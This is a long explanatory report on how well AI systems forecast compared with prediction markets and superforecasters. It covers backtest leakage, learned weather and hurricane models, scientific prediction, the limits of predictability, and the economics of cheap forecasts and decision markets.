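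Dominus tested both worries on 423,396 forecasts, comparing each of 527 entries with the market. With that many tests, some will look significant by chance, so Dominus used a correction that limits the expected share of false positives to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

Without the correction, two entries beat the market. Cassi's system was better by 0.022 on the Brier scale (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median by 0.017 (p = 0.017). But about 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, and if none of them had a real advantage, chance alone would make about two look better.

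Dominus thinks it is fair to judge these two without the correction because others had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the Institute singled out because it topped the same leaderboard.

The test is also a little harder than Dominus's summary implies. It compares entries with the price on the day forecasts were due, while Dominus says that no entry demonstrably beat the price it was shown. The price in the prompt was ten days older and less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0843 against 0.0767 for the newer price on 3,175 questions. A forecaster could therefore improve on the price it saw and still do worse than the newer one. On the published leaderboard, copying the older price would earn about 70.9 on the index. Roughly a quarter of the 273 entries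 score higher than that, though some of them will have been lucky.

Weaker models get nearly all their accuracy from the market price. The Institute runs some basic models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. They score 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it, which is still below what they would score by repeating the price unchanged.

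The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and some used them. One wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. So the objection that market questions don't measure independent forecasting applies to the superforecasters as well as the AI systems. On this evidence, it isn't firmly established that either the best AI system or the superforecasters are more accurate than the market, and the benchmark can't show which of the two is more accurate.

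Good Judgment thinks a different test does show a difference between AI and superforecasters. The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the superforecasters did best, while the AI system did about as well as the market and, as its explanations show, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system had dipped below 90%. Good Judgment concludes that an AI system anchored to the market can't avoid the market's overreactions.

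This may well be a weakness of that particular system. But the Fed makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, and market prices usually imply that one outcome is nearly certain by the time of the meeting. If the market probability is 92% and the event happens, a forecaster who said 100% beats the market's Brier score by less than 0.01. It would take many meetings to show that the superforecasters know something that market prices don't reflect.

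### Why backtests are easy to fool

AI researchers were already reporting results close to parity with human crowds in 2024. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) mentions two examples. Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched for news and approached the accuracy of the crowds on several forecasting platforms, and Schoenegger and colleagues found that a combination of 12 models rivalled a human crowd. Yet in the first half of 2025, the Pros still beat the best bots easily.

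Part of the explanation is that these comparisons were easier. They measured AI against the crowd on a forecasting website rather than a hand-picked team, and Schoenegger and colleagues used only 31 questions. Another part is that many early results, including those of Halawi and colleagues, came from backtesting, which tests a forecaster on questions that have already been resolved. Backtests are popular because they give results at once, while a live test can take months. But they are valid only if no information about the outcome reaches the forecaster. Such leakage inflates scores, and it is hard to say now by how much in any particular early result.

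Leakage can come from the model's own memory, because the model may have read in training about events that happened before its cutoff date. Telling it to use only what was known in, for example, March 2024 doesn't prevent this. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) describes a test of such instructions on nine models and 470 Metaculus questions. The models did not do equally well on questions that resolved before their true cutoff and questions that resolved after it, as they would have if they could ignore what they knew.

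This kind of leakage doesn't always show up in average scores. Li and colleagues gave models thousands of Polymarket questions without letting them search, and the Claude models' Brier scores were slightly better on questions from after the cutoff. But heavily traded events were harder for the Claude models than obscure ones only after the cutoff, which suggests that the models were drawing on memory for the earlier questions.

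Search engines are the other main source of leakage. Developers usually limit searches to pages published before a certain date, but a page can keep its old date after someone updates it. For example, a preview of a football match may become a report of the result at the same address. Search engines also rank old pages using what interests people today, so an article about a minor candidate may rise to the top because the candidate later won. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) measured this leakage by searching for evidence on open questions, then repeating the searches with date filters after the questions had resolved. For up to 92% of the questions, the new results all but stated the outcome.

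The choice of questions can also leak the answers. Some developers generate questions from news articles that report the outcome, and in one large set more than 40% of the questions contained the answer before editing. Another benchmark, Hindcast, keeps only markets where Reddit posts had strongly supported the side that later won, so a forecaster that simply trusts Reddit will score very well on it.

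### Backtests that leak less

Tao and colleagues deal with the search problem by saving search results while the questions are still open. From 14 September 2026, they searched for evidence on 150 prediction-market questions every two days for two weeks, using four search services, and stored all 131,000 results. Anyone can replay that fortnight with a new forecasting method. A result returned on 20 September can't contain news from the 25th, whatever date the page carries. To stop models relying on memory, the rules limit each model's test to questions that opened after its release. They also hide results that show the question's own market price.

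Under these conditions, every model tested was less accurate than the market. Where the gap was large, public information that the model lacked explained nearly three times as much of it as misreading the evidence did. Changing the search service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models.

The ranking may partly reflect which model has the better search tool, which makes it harder to tell how good each model is at forecasting. The comparison with the market is also limited, because the models in ForecastGym could read only the results of stored searches and couldn't follow up leads of their own.

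Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, let models do their own research. Their benchmark, FABench, has 287 questions, which models answer as if the date were 1 July 2026. The models can search the live web and about 20 million news pages that a web archive had captured before that date. Before a model sees a live page, a second model checks it for anything published after that date. The second model sees neither the question nor the answer, so it can't favour pages that support the right answer. It withheld 16% of the pages. When the researchers had it re-examine 3,087 decisions more carefully, it found 14 pages that it should have blocked.

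AI models did better in FABench than in ForecastGym. FABench includes 54 questions that were also trading on Polymarket, and it kept prediction-market sites out of the models' search results. With search, six of the eight models scored close to the market, from 1.8 points below it to 2.7 points above it on the Brier Index. Without search, all eight scored below it. This is some evidence that AI forecasters' accuracy doesn't come only from copying market prices, although news articles can still mention what markets expect. A sample of 54 questions is also too small to establish a lead of two or three points.

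Leakage could still explain part of this. Most of the models came out after 1 July, and the researchers wrote some of the questions when they could already see the outcomes. But without search the best model scored only 55, compared with 50 for always answering 50%, so the models don't seem to have memorised the answers. The archive alone, which can't contain later news, produced about four fifths of the improvement from search.

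Saving evidence in advance is the safest method, but someone has to plan the questions and searches before the events happen. Screening pages afterwards works for almost any past date but requires trusting the reviewer. A similar system, Agentic Time Machine, gives its filter the right answer to help detect leaks. Wang and colleagues point out that such a filter can remove a legitimate forecast just because it turned out to be correct, as happened with an article predicting award nominations.

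### What "parity" covers

All of these tests favour questions that resolve soon. The spring FutureEval questions had all resolved by the end of May, and ForecastGym's questions closed within 14 days of being chosen. ForecastBench also asks about longer periods, but it can score a market question only once it resolves, and more than a third of the market questions the superforecasters answered in 2024 were still unresolved two years later. Very little direct evidence compares AI forecasters with superforecasters on questions five or ten years ahead.

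The tests also use questions that someone has already written, so none of them measures how well a forecaster decides what to ask and what would count as a yes, which Good Judgment considers part of the job. Some of the questions are also easy. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, meaning traders already considered the answers nearly certain.

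Finally, a model can be as good as a superforecaster and still not be reliably right. On about a quarter of FABench's questions, the models did worse on average than someone who always says 50%, with or without search. In one case, the published forecasts all overestimated how much a film would earn on its opening weekend. The models found those forecasts and repeated the mistake.

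## In which fields does AI improve prediction, and where does accuracy run out?

ForecastBench and FutureEval mix questions about politics, sport, business and science, so their overall scores don't show the large differences between fields. AI has improved prediction most clearly in meteorology, where machine-learning models now beat older computer models and, on some measures, official human forecasts. In laboratory science, AI's accuracy ranges from well above that of human experts to no better than quoting the base rate.

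### Learning the weather from old weather

A conventional weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, then uses a supercomputer to solve the equations for how air and heat move. A learned model starts from a similar estimate but uses a neural network instead of programmed equations. Developers train the network on about 40 years of weather records to predict the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead. For longer forecasts, the model uses each prediction as the next starting point (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*).

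*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes the type of network behind Google DeepMind's forecasts. The network takes two states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the next one. Each state contains six quantities at 13 heights and six more at the surface, for points about 28 km apart across the globe. A 15-day forecast takes sixty steps and just under a minute on one AI chip. Random numbers fed into the network make each run slightly different, so repeated runs give a range of possible weather.

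The Brier score works only for events that either happen or don't, so Alet and colleagues train the network with a related score for quantities. The score takes two of the network's forecasts, averages their distances from the true value, and subtracts half the distance between them. A lower score is better. If the true temperature is 20°C, forecasts of 18 and 22 score 2 − 2 = 0, while two forecasts of 22 score 2 − 0 = 2. Without the subtraction, the network would score best by repeating the same middle forecast, which would give no sign of how wrong it might be.

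The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reports accuracy gains of up to 20%, using about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. But learned models still depend on physics-based ones. The 40 years of training records come from a physics-based model that scientists corrected with observations, and the starting point for each new forecast comes from a similar process.

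### Hurricanes

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), published in Nature in August, reports that the model's three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, for both a storm's path and its strength. The company trained the model on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms, and it compares the gain to a decade of normal progress.

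That test used storms from 2023 and 2024. The US National Hurricane Center has since compared the model with its own official forecasts during the live 2025 season. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that the model predicted the paths of Atlantic storms slightly better than the Center did up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it predicted paths better from two to five days ahead. The Center predicted the strength of Atlantic storms at least as well as the model did.

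The model's lead on storm paths grew in 2026. By 6 September its five-day forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The model and the official forecasts were about equally accurate on storm strength, and both did worse than HCCA, the Center's own method for combining several models and correcting their biases.

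James Franklin, who compiled the 2026 figures, co-wrote DeepMind's Nature paper, as did Cangialosi and Martinez. This potential conflict of interest matters less than it would in many fields, because the score is the distance between the storm's forecast and actual positions.

The Center's forecasters look at the AI models before they issue a forecast, so a 30% gap means that their changes, or their reliance on other models, made the forecast less accurate. The Center deliberately accepts some of this loss because computer models can swing back and forth every few hours, and officials deciding whether to evacuate a coast need a steady forecast. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smaller average error, but Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

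The specialists also have information the models lack. Dan Brown of the Hurricane Center points out that an algorithm doesn't analyze live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026).

Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the western Florida Panhandle, in October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first predicted it would head for southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Panhandle from the start. Errors this large affect which towns evacuate, though one storm is little evidence of a model's overall accuracy.

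### Predicting experiments

Language models had an early success in science on BrainBench, a test built from abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience* and described in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. Each item shows a real abstract next to a version with the result changed, and the task is to pick the real one. Language models averaged 81%, compared with 63% for 171 neuroscientists and 50% for guessing.

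Telling a real abstract from an edited one is easier than predicting a result from scratch, because the right answer is on the page and the edited abstract may read slightly oddly. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* reports that adding human experts' judgments to the models', weighted by confidence, still improved on the models alone.

Language models have also done well at predicting how people respond in surveys. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments, which test, for example, whether a message changes people's opinions. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters. The correlation was just as high for unpublished studies, which the model could not have memorised.

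Models do less well on newer tests in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (2026) has 405 tasks from recent studies in physics, biology and chemistry. Models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts got about 20%. The experts were much better than the models at telling which outcomes they could predict. They got about 5% right when they thought the outcome couldn't be known without running the experiment, and about 80% when they thought it was most predictable. A laboratory could therefore act on the experts' confident predictions and ignore the rest.

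*Science Prediction Universe* (November 2026) gives AI agents an experimental set-up and a list of candidates, such as different reaction conditions, and asks them to rank the candidates by how they will turn out. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than a random one, the best of 13 agents scored 0.478 and the worst 0.227. The best agent's rankings could help a laboratory decide what to try first, but they couldn't replace the experiments.

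The gains were smallest in a test of biological evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) gave models real data from drug, gene-editing and genetic studies and had them judge hypotheses. The models' Brier scores were about the same as a forecaster would get by always predicting the base rate.

The models still learned something from the evidence. Their forecasts were also underconfident, which worsened their scores, so they could match the base rate only by giving higher probabilities, on average, to events that happened than to events that didn't. Recalibrated forecasts should therefore beat the base rate.

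### Finance

Most of the evidence on finance comes from people with something to sell. One founder told Scott Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and another reported beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. Market Pulse, a Metaculus finance tournament in which Preseen's AI system beat every human entrant, provides somewhat better evidence. Alexander guesses in Astral Codex Ten that AI systems are very slightly better than the best people at forecasting finance and very slightly worse at forecasting everything else.

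Even a real advantage may not last. The founder with the $2 million didn't expect to repeat that gain, because the AI had already made the easiest profits and rivals were now running similar systems.

### Why the weather is a good subject for AI

Weather forecasters have a lot of data. Forty years of records at six-hour intervals contain about 58,000 snapshots of the whole atmosphere, while the United States held ten presidential elections in the same period. Learned models can also use what happened in one region to forecast similar weather in another, so they learn more from the same records.

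Feedback is also quick. The Hurricane Center issues a forecast for each storm every six hours and can check it within days, so developers soon find out whether a change has helped. Someone who forecasts whether a treaty will last 20 years may never find out whether a change in method has helped.

Finally, the process that produces weather is stable. Air obeys the same physical laws as it did in 1985, while political leaders, alliances and weapons change. Finance has plentiful data and quick feedback, but traders respond to each other's methods, so a pattern can disappear once enough of them know about it. Learned weather models also do worse where the past is a poor guide. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, these models are known to fail at forecasting extremes more severe than any in their training data.

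Language models forecast political events about as well as the best human forecasters, even though they have few comparable cases to learn from. They can use base rates from loosely similar events and read the news, as people do. This may explain how they match people, but it doesn't show that they can do much better.

### Are the best human forecasters close to the limit?

In a passage that Alexander quotes, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that much of the error in these forecasts is irreducible, and that people are already close to the limit of possible accuracy.

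The results so far don't refute this. AI forecasters improved quickly and then matched the Metaculus Pros in two successive seasons, which could happen if both were near a ceiling or if AI were about to overtake the Pros. In July 2026, Alexander expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. The prediction could also be hard to settle, because it applies especially to teams of people with "simple automated tools". If those tools eventually include an AI forecaster, the team can always match the AI by copying its forecasts.

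Some older evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor. In 2010, Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues compared prediction markets with simple statistical models. The football model used only home advantage and the two American football teams' records, and the film model used the number of screens and Google search traffic. The markets' typical errors were only about 3% smaller than the models' for football and 6% smaller for films. If thousands of people betting money can barely improve on such simple models, perhaps there isn't much more accuracy to gain.

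In his reply, Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander points out that the same gains look bigger next to other improvements. Adding the teams' records to home advantage improved the football forecasts by 0.8 percentage points, and the market added another 0.4, half as much as knowing how good the teams were.

He also argues that sport is a special case, because leagues use salary caps and draft systems to keep matches close. Goel, Reeves and colleagues had already addressed this objection by looking separately at games between teams with winning records and teams with losing records. In those games, the two betting markets missed the margin by about 13.0 and 13.2 points, against 13.5 for the simple model. At least within one sport, uneven games didn't give the markets a much bigger advantage over the model.

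Alexander's best evidence that geopolitics is different is that the Pros beat a forecaster who always says 50% by 0.13 on the Brier scale, while the sports markets beat one by only 0.04. This comparison overstates the Pros' skill, because many geopolitical questions have an obvious answer, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, and anyone can beat 50% on those. The larger margin shows that geopolitical questions are easier on average, but it doesn't measure how much uncertainty an AI could remove from the hard ones.

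### Alexander's three anchors

To estimate how good the best possible AI might be, Alexander places forecasters on a scale based on Metaculus scores. Perfect foresight scores about 100, the Pros about 35, and Samotsvety, a team of unusually successful forecasters, between 40 and 50. He then uses three past improvements as "anchors" for how far AI might surpass the best people.

For each anchor, he imagines a prediction market at 50% on an event that later happens, and estimates the average probability the AI would have given.

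| The AI improves on the best people as much as… | Highest score | Average probability for events that happen | Implied Brier score | Forecasts that would give this average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| markets improved on simple models | 56 | 54% | 0.23 | 64% and 36% |
| Samotsvety improved on ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% | 0.22 | 67% and 33% |
| the best chess play improves on top grandmasters | 85 | 62% | 0.19 | 74% and 26% |

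The last two columns are our calculations from Alexander's percentages, and they assume that the market and the AI are both well calibrated. They show that 54% is more impressive than it sounds. Suppose the AI assigns a probability of 64% on half of these questions and 36% on the other half. Of the events that happen, 64% will come from the first group, so the average probability the AI gave them is 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36, or about 54%. Its forecast on each question differs from the market's 50% by 14 percentage points. Still, the Brier score improves only from 0.25 to 0.23, so most of the uncertainty remains.

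The second and third anchors depend heavily on Samotsvety's score. The 50 comes from the team's own track record page, which Alexander calls "something of an advertisement", and a reviewer suggested 40 for messier conditions. A score of 50 puts Samotsvety 15 points ahead of the Pros, and another gain of that size gives 65. With a score of 40, the lead is 5 points and the result is 45. The chess anchor adds three times the lead to Samotsvety's score, so it could be anywhere from 55 to 95.

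Chess is also a doubtful guide to how much AI can improve forecasting. Alexander uses it only to estimate how far top humans are from perfect play. Some of his readers objected that a chess program can practise against itself millions of times, and he answers that his estimate doesn't depend on how an AI learns. But chess has no hidden information or luck, so a better player can always find a better move if there is one. In forecasting, part of the gap between the best people and a perfect score can't be closed, and we can't use chess to estimate how much.

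All three anchors depend on at least one more improvement of a familiar size, and Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that one is available. Alexander doesn't claim to have refuted them. He gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top humans, and he admits that some of his conversions between scales were rough and relied on AI. The anchors are most useful for showing that even under an optimistic guess, the AI would still be far from certain.

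### Irreducible uncertainty and ordinary ignorance

To settle the argument, we would need to know how much of the remaining error is irreducible, which is difficult because something that looks random to one forecaster may be known to another. Alet and colleagues account for two kinds of uncertainty separately in their weather model. They train four versions of the network, and the differences between their forecasts reflect what the network failed to learn from limited data. Random numbers inside each version represent details missing from the weather records. The model treats these details as chance, though better instruments could measure some of them.

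Some errors come from misusing information the forecaster already has. The European Centre's AI model predicted storms' paths well but underestimated their strength so badly that historical averages were more accurate. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a fix that cut the error to about a third of its original size in backtests on 2025 storms.

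Other errors come from missing information. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the Hurricane Center's track forecasts are more accurate when US coastal warnings are in force, and they think this is because more aircraft then fly into the storm to take measurements. A geopolitical forecaster may also lack a fact that somebody else knows, such as an order a general has already signed. But if the general hasn't decided yet, the missing information may not exist.

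Better forecasts can show that some of the old error was removable. Over the past couple of decades, for example, the Hurricane Center has cut its track errors for one to three days ahead by about 75%. A plateau in accuracy is much weaker evidence that the remaining error can't be reduced, since all the forecasters may be missing the same data or making the same mistake.

Meteorologists can estimate how far ahead the weather is predictable by running a detailed simulation twice from almost identical starting points and seeing how long the two runs stay similar. Nobody has a simulation of world politics good enough for that.

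### Why large gains in skill buy little extra range

*What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* (Zhang and Emanuel, 2019) used this method. Useful forecasts of day-to-day weather reached about ten days ahead at the time, and the paper found that making the error in the starting conditions ten times smaller would add at most five days.

The reason is that errors multiply. If an error doubles every T days, a forecast stays useful for

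range = T × log₂(largest tolerable error / starting error)

If a forecast's error doubles every T days, halving the starting error extends the forecast by only T days, however good it already was. Cutting the starting error to a tenth extends it by about 3.3 × T days, so if that cut adds five days, the error doubles about every day and a half.

Hurricane forecasts show roughly the same thing. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official track forecast was off by an average of 53 nautical miles two days ahead and 162 five days ahead, so the error doubled about every 1.9 days. At that rate, making errors 30% smaller extends the forecast by only about one day at the same accuracy, which is close to the gain DeepMind reported. An extra day is very valuable to people who have to evacuate.

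For the atmosphere as a whole, the formula is probably too optimistic, because it implies that the range grows without limit as the starting error shrinks. In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow faster than large ones and then spread to larger scales, which is the strict meaning of the butterfly effect. Suppose the first tenfold improvement in measurement adds five days to the forecast range, the next adds two and a half, and each one after that adds half as much as the one before. The total gain could then never exceed ten days, however much measurement improved. Kerry Emanuel, quoted by Penn State, puts the limit for weather at around two weeks.

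Learned weather models seem to forecast well partly because they don't reproduce the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared versions of Pangu-Weather, a learned model, and found that the one with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one with one-hour steps did so for 2.0 days. Shorter steps give errors more chances to build up, but the researchers think the main reason is that the data for longer steps leave out small, fast changes. The network learns the average effect of these changes without following each one, so small errors grow more slowly.

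This helps explain a success that surprised experts. By one old estimate, forecasting from past data alone would take 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate was for a method that looks for a past day almost identical to today and copies what happened next. Neural networks learn general patterns instead, and 40 years of records were enough.

The two-week limit may be wrong too. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, another learned model, until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days.

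However, finding those starting conditions required knowing the outcome, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. The same starting conditions reduced Pangu-Weather's error by at most 21%, which suggests that many of the adjustments were compensating for faults in GraphCast. Learned models also tend to fail to reproduce the butterfly effect, so they aren't well suited to testing how much it limits forecasts of the real atmosphere.

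An easier way to forecast further ahead is to predict less detail. Vonich and Hakim cite earlier work in which the average of many weather forecasts stayed useful for about 23 days, because averaging removes the details that no single run can get right. Political forecasters can do the same by asking whether a government will fall within five years instead of in which month it will fall.

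## What changes when forecasts become fast and cheap?

Even if AI forecasters never became more accurate than superforecasters, they would change how people use forecasts, because they produce each one in minutes for a few dollars. Until recently, only a few institutions paid for careful forecasts, and only on their most important questions.

### What a forecast costs

An $8 forecast that Scott Alexander described on Astral Codex Ten shows how much research an AI forecaster can do in five minutes. He asked FutureSearch's AI forecaster whether a new project to end respiratory infections was likely to succeed. Within two minutes, it had started three sub-agents and read 16 websites, and its answer cited 212 sources. It gave a low probability because several unlikely things would all have to happen. More than 200 viruses cause colds, people may not bother to use a nasal spray regularly for a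 mild illness, and the United States doesn't routinely count colds, so even a real drop in infections might be hard to prove.

A human panel would have taken weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, and forecasting is only part of the work. The client also has to find the forecasters, agree with them on what the question means (for example, whether to count colds or people who catch one), and then persuade colleagues to take the answer seriously.

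The $8 leaves out the work of building the system. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026), in *Programming Prescience*, interviewed 15 people whose bots had won prizes in a forecasting tournament. Building a competitive bot takes anywhere from hours to months, and the builders often added features that didn't help. But they can reuse a finished bot, whereas a human panel has to start again with every question. If someone puts $20,000 worth of time into a bot that then makes 10,000 forecasts, that adds $2 to the cost of each.

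### When is a forecast worth buying?

A forecast is worth buying if the expected gain from a changed decision is more than its price. Economists call this gain the value of information:

value of a forecast = expected result of deciding with it − expected result of deciding without it

Suppose a café owner is deciding whether to buy extra stock for a street festival that has a 60% chance of going ahead. The stock will earn $2,000 if the festival goes ahead and lose $2,000 if it doesn't. Without a forecast, the owner should buy the stock, because the expected gain is 0.6 × $2,000 − 0.4 × $2,000 = $400.

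Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster is equally likely to give 80% or 40%. At 80%, the owner buys the stock and expects to gain $1,200. At 40%, buying would lose $400 on average, so the owner doesn't buy and gains nothing. Averaged over the two forecasts, the owner's expected gain is $600, which is $200 more than without the forecast.

The forecast is therefore worth a tenth of the amount at stake. At $20,000, it is worth buying only if the owner could gain or lose more than $200,000. At $10, it is worth buying whenever more than $100 is at stake, as it is in many of the decisions a small business makes in a week.

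If a forecast costs $10, the owner's time may cost more than the forecast. If wording the question and reading the answer takes $40 worth of time, the total is $50 and the smallest stake worth forecasting rises to $500. A forecast is worth nothing if it can't change the decision, for example if the forecaster would say either 65% or 55% and the owner should buy the stock in both cases.

Faster forecasts are useful even if they are no cheaper. If a supplier needs an answer by Friday, a forecast that takes three weeks will arrive too late to use.

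### Keeping forecasts up to date

Forecasts that cost little can be repeated often. In the US intelligence tournament, superforecasters made about eight forecasts per question. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading test in which AI models reviewed the news and their bets every 15 to 45 minutes for 57 days.

Constant updating can still get expensive. Repeating an $8 forecast every hour for a year would cost about $70,000, and even a 60-cent forecast would cost about $5,300. It would usually make more sense to check the news often and repeat the full forecast only when something relevant has happened.

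Prediction markets already update continuously, but only on questions that attract traders. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) describes weekly markets on COVID-19 cases that Kalshi ran in 2021, which attracted about $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain level, which they then did. The article argues that markets can monitor known risks but are poor at detecting new ones, because a story has to be big before enough people bet on it. An AI forecaster doesn't need traders, so it could watch thousands of obscure risks, though it might also have missed Omicron.

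### Writing the questions

Thousands of forecasts require thousands of questions, each with its own resolution criteria. Methods that turn news articles into training questions, such as the one in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, don't produce questions about what will happen next, because each question is about something the article has already reported.

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about the future and resolve them several months later. They estimate that about 96% of the questions were unambiguous and resolvable, a higher rate than on Metaculus, where people choose the questions. The agents resolved about 95% correctly.

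A 5% error rate in the answers used to score forecasts is fine for many purposes, but it matters more as forecasters improve. If one in twenty of those answers is wrong, someone with perfect foresight would score 0.05 on yes-or-no questions instead of 0. The best model in this test scored 0.134, so errors in the answers could account for a noticeable part of its apparent error.

Questions with clear answers are also easier to write than questions that help with a decision. It is easy to check whether two governments announce a joint committee, but the answer may not help much in predicting whether they will cooperate.

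### Comparing policies

Suppose a city has ten transport plans and wants to know the chance of meeting each of six targets by each of three dates under each plan. That requires 180 conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. At 60 cents each, they would cost $108.

The plan with the most favorable forecast will probably turn out worse than predicted. If ten plans are equally good and each forecast has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the highest forecast will be about 8 points too high on average. Errors that affect all the plans equally matter less because they don't change the ranking.

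A more serious problem is that a conditional forecast doesn't necessarily show what choosing a policy would cause. Alexander's example is a Democratic Party choosing between Gavin Newsom and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for president. Suppose the party is more likely to choose Ocasio-Cortez, a socialist, during an economic crisis, when voters are also more likely to turn against the Republicans. Here are some invented numbers:

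| | Economic crisis (50% chance) | No crisis (50% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the party nominates Ocasio-Cortez | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that she wins if nominated | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that Newsom wins if nominated | 90% | 50% |

Suppose Newsom has a 90% chance of winning if there is a crisis and 50% if there isn't, while Ocasio-Cortez has 80% and 40%. Newsom is the stronger candidate either way. But if we learn that the party has nominated Ocasio-Cortez, there is probably a crisis (an 80% chance), so her chance of winning is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%. If the party has nominated Newsom, there probably isn't a crisis (only a 20% chance), so his chance is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%. Both forecasts are correct, but a party that used them to pick a candidate would pick the weaker one.

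To find the effect of the choice itself, the forecaster has to assume the same probability of a crisis for each candidate. Newsom's chance is then 70% and Ocasio-Cortez's is 60%. This works only if the forecaster has thought of everything that affects both the nomination and the election.

Betting on policies can also reward lying. In a decision market, traders forecast the result of each option, and a rule uses their forecasts to choose one. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that traders may have a reason to lie if the rule always picks the option with the best forecast. Suppose a city chooses between two plans this way and cancels all bets on the plan it rejects. The market gives plan A a 78% chance of success and plan B 30%, but you know that the true chances are 80% and 70%. If you correct both forecasts, the city chooses A, and you earn almost nothing because you barely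 changed A's forecast. If you instead push A down to 60% and raise B to 70%, the city chooses B, and you get paid for your large, accurate correction to B's forecast.

The city can solve this by choosing partly at random, so that every plan has some chance, and paying more for bets on the plans least likely to be chosen. Honest forecasts then earn the most on average, but the city must sometimes adopt a plan it thinks is worse. Choosing candidates at random would also solve the problem with the election forecasts, because the choice wouldn't depend on the economy, but no party would do this.

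An AI forecaster that isn't betting has no such reason to lie. Alexander suggests asking it for the causal effect, and FutureSearch added this feature after seeing a draft of his article. But nobody can check the answer directly, because the party will nominate only one candidate.

Randomized experiments make it possible to check causal forecasts. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) covers 3,068 effects from 39 papers and concludes that AI forecasts can help people form a first estimate of what a policy will do, but it doesn't suggest that they should replace experiments. It argues that decision-makers often have no experiment to consult, and that an AI forecast then only has to be better than a human guess.

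### People working with AI

In an early experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues let some of their 991 participants use an AI assistant while forecasting. Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Boosts Human Forecasting Accuracy by 24-28%* reports that the assistant helped regardless of people's skill. It helped even when the researchers had prompted it to be overconfident. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that the study doesn't show why the assistant helped. AI forecasters were much weaker then. Now that the AI is often more accurate than its user, it is less clear what the user adds.

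*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a small pilot that used questions from Polymarket. People worked in teams of three, with or without AI, but each person made their own forecasts.

| How they forecast | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopting the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Using the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
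| Reasoning back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The people with AI averaged about 0.136, hardly better than those without it and much worse than the AI alone. Most would have done better by copying the AI's forecasts. Those who used it to check their own guess did worse than if they had always said 50%.

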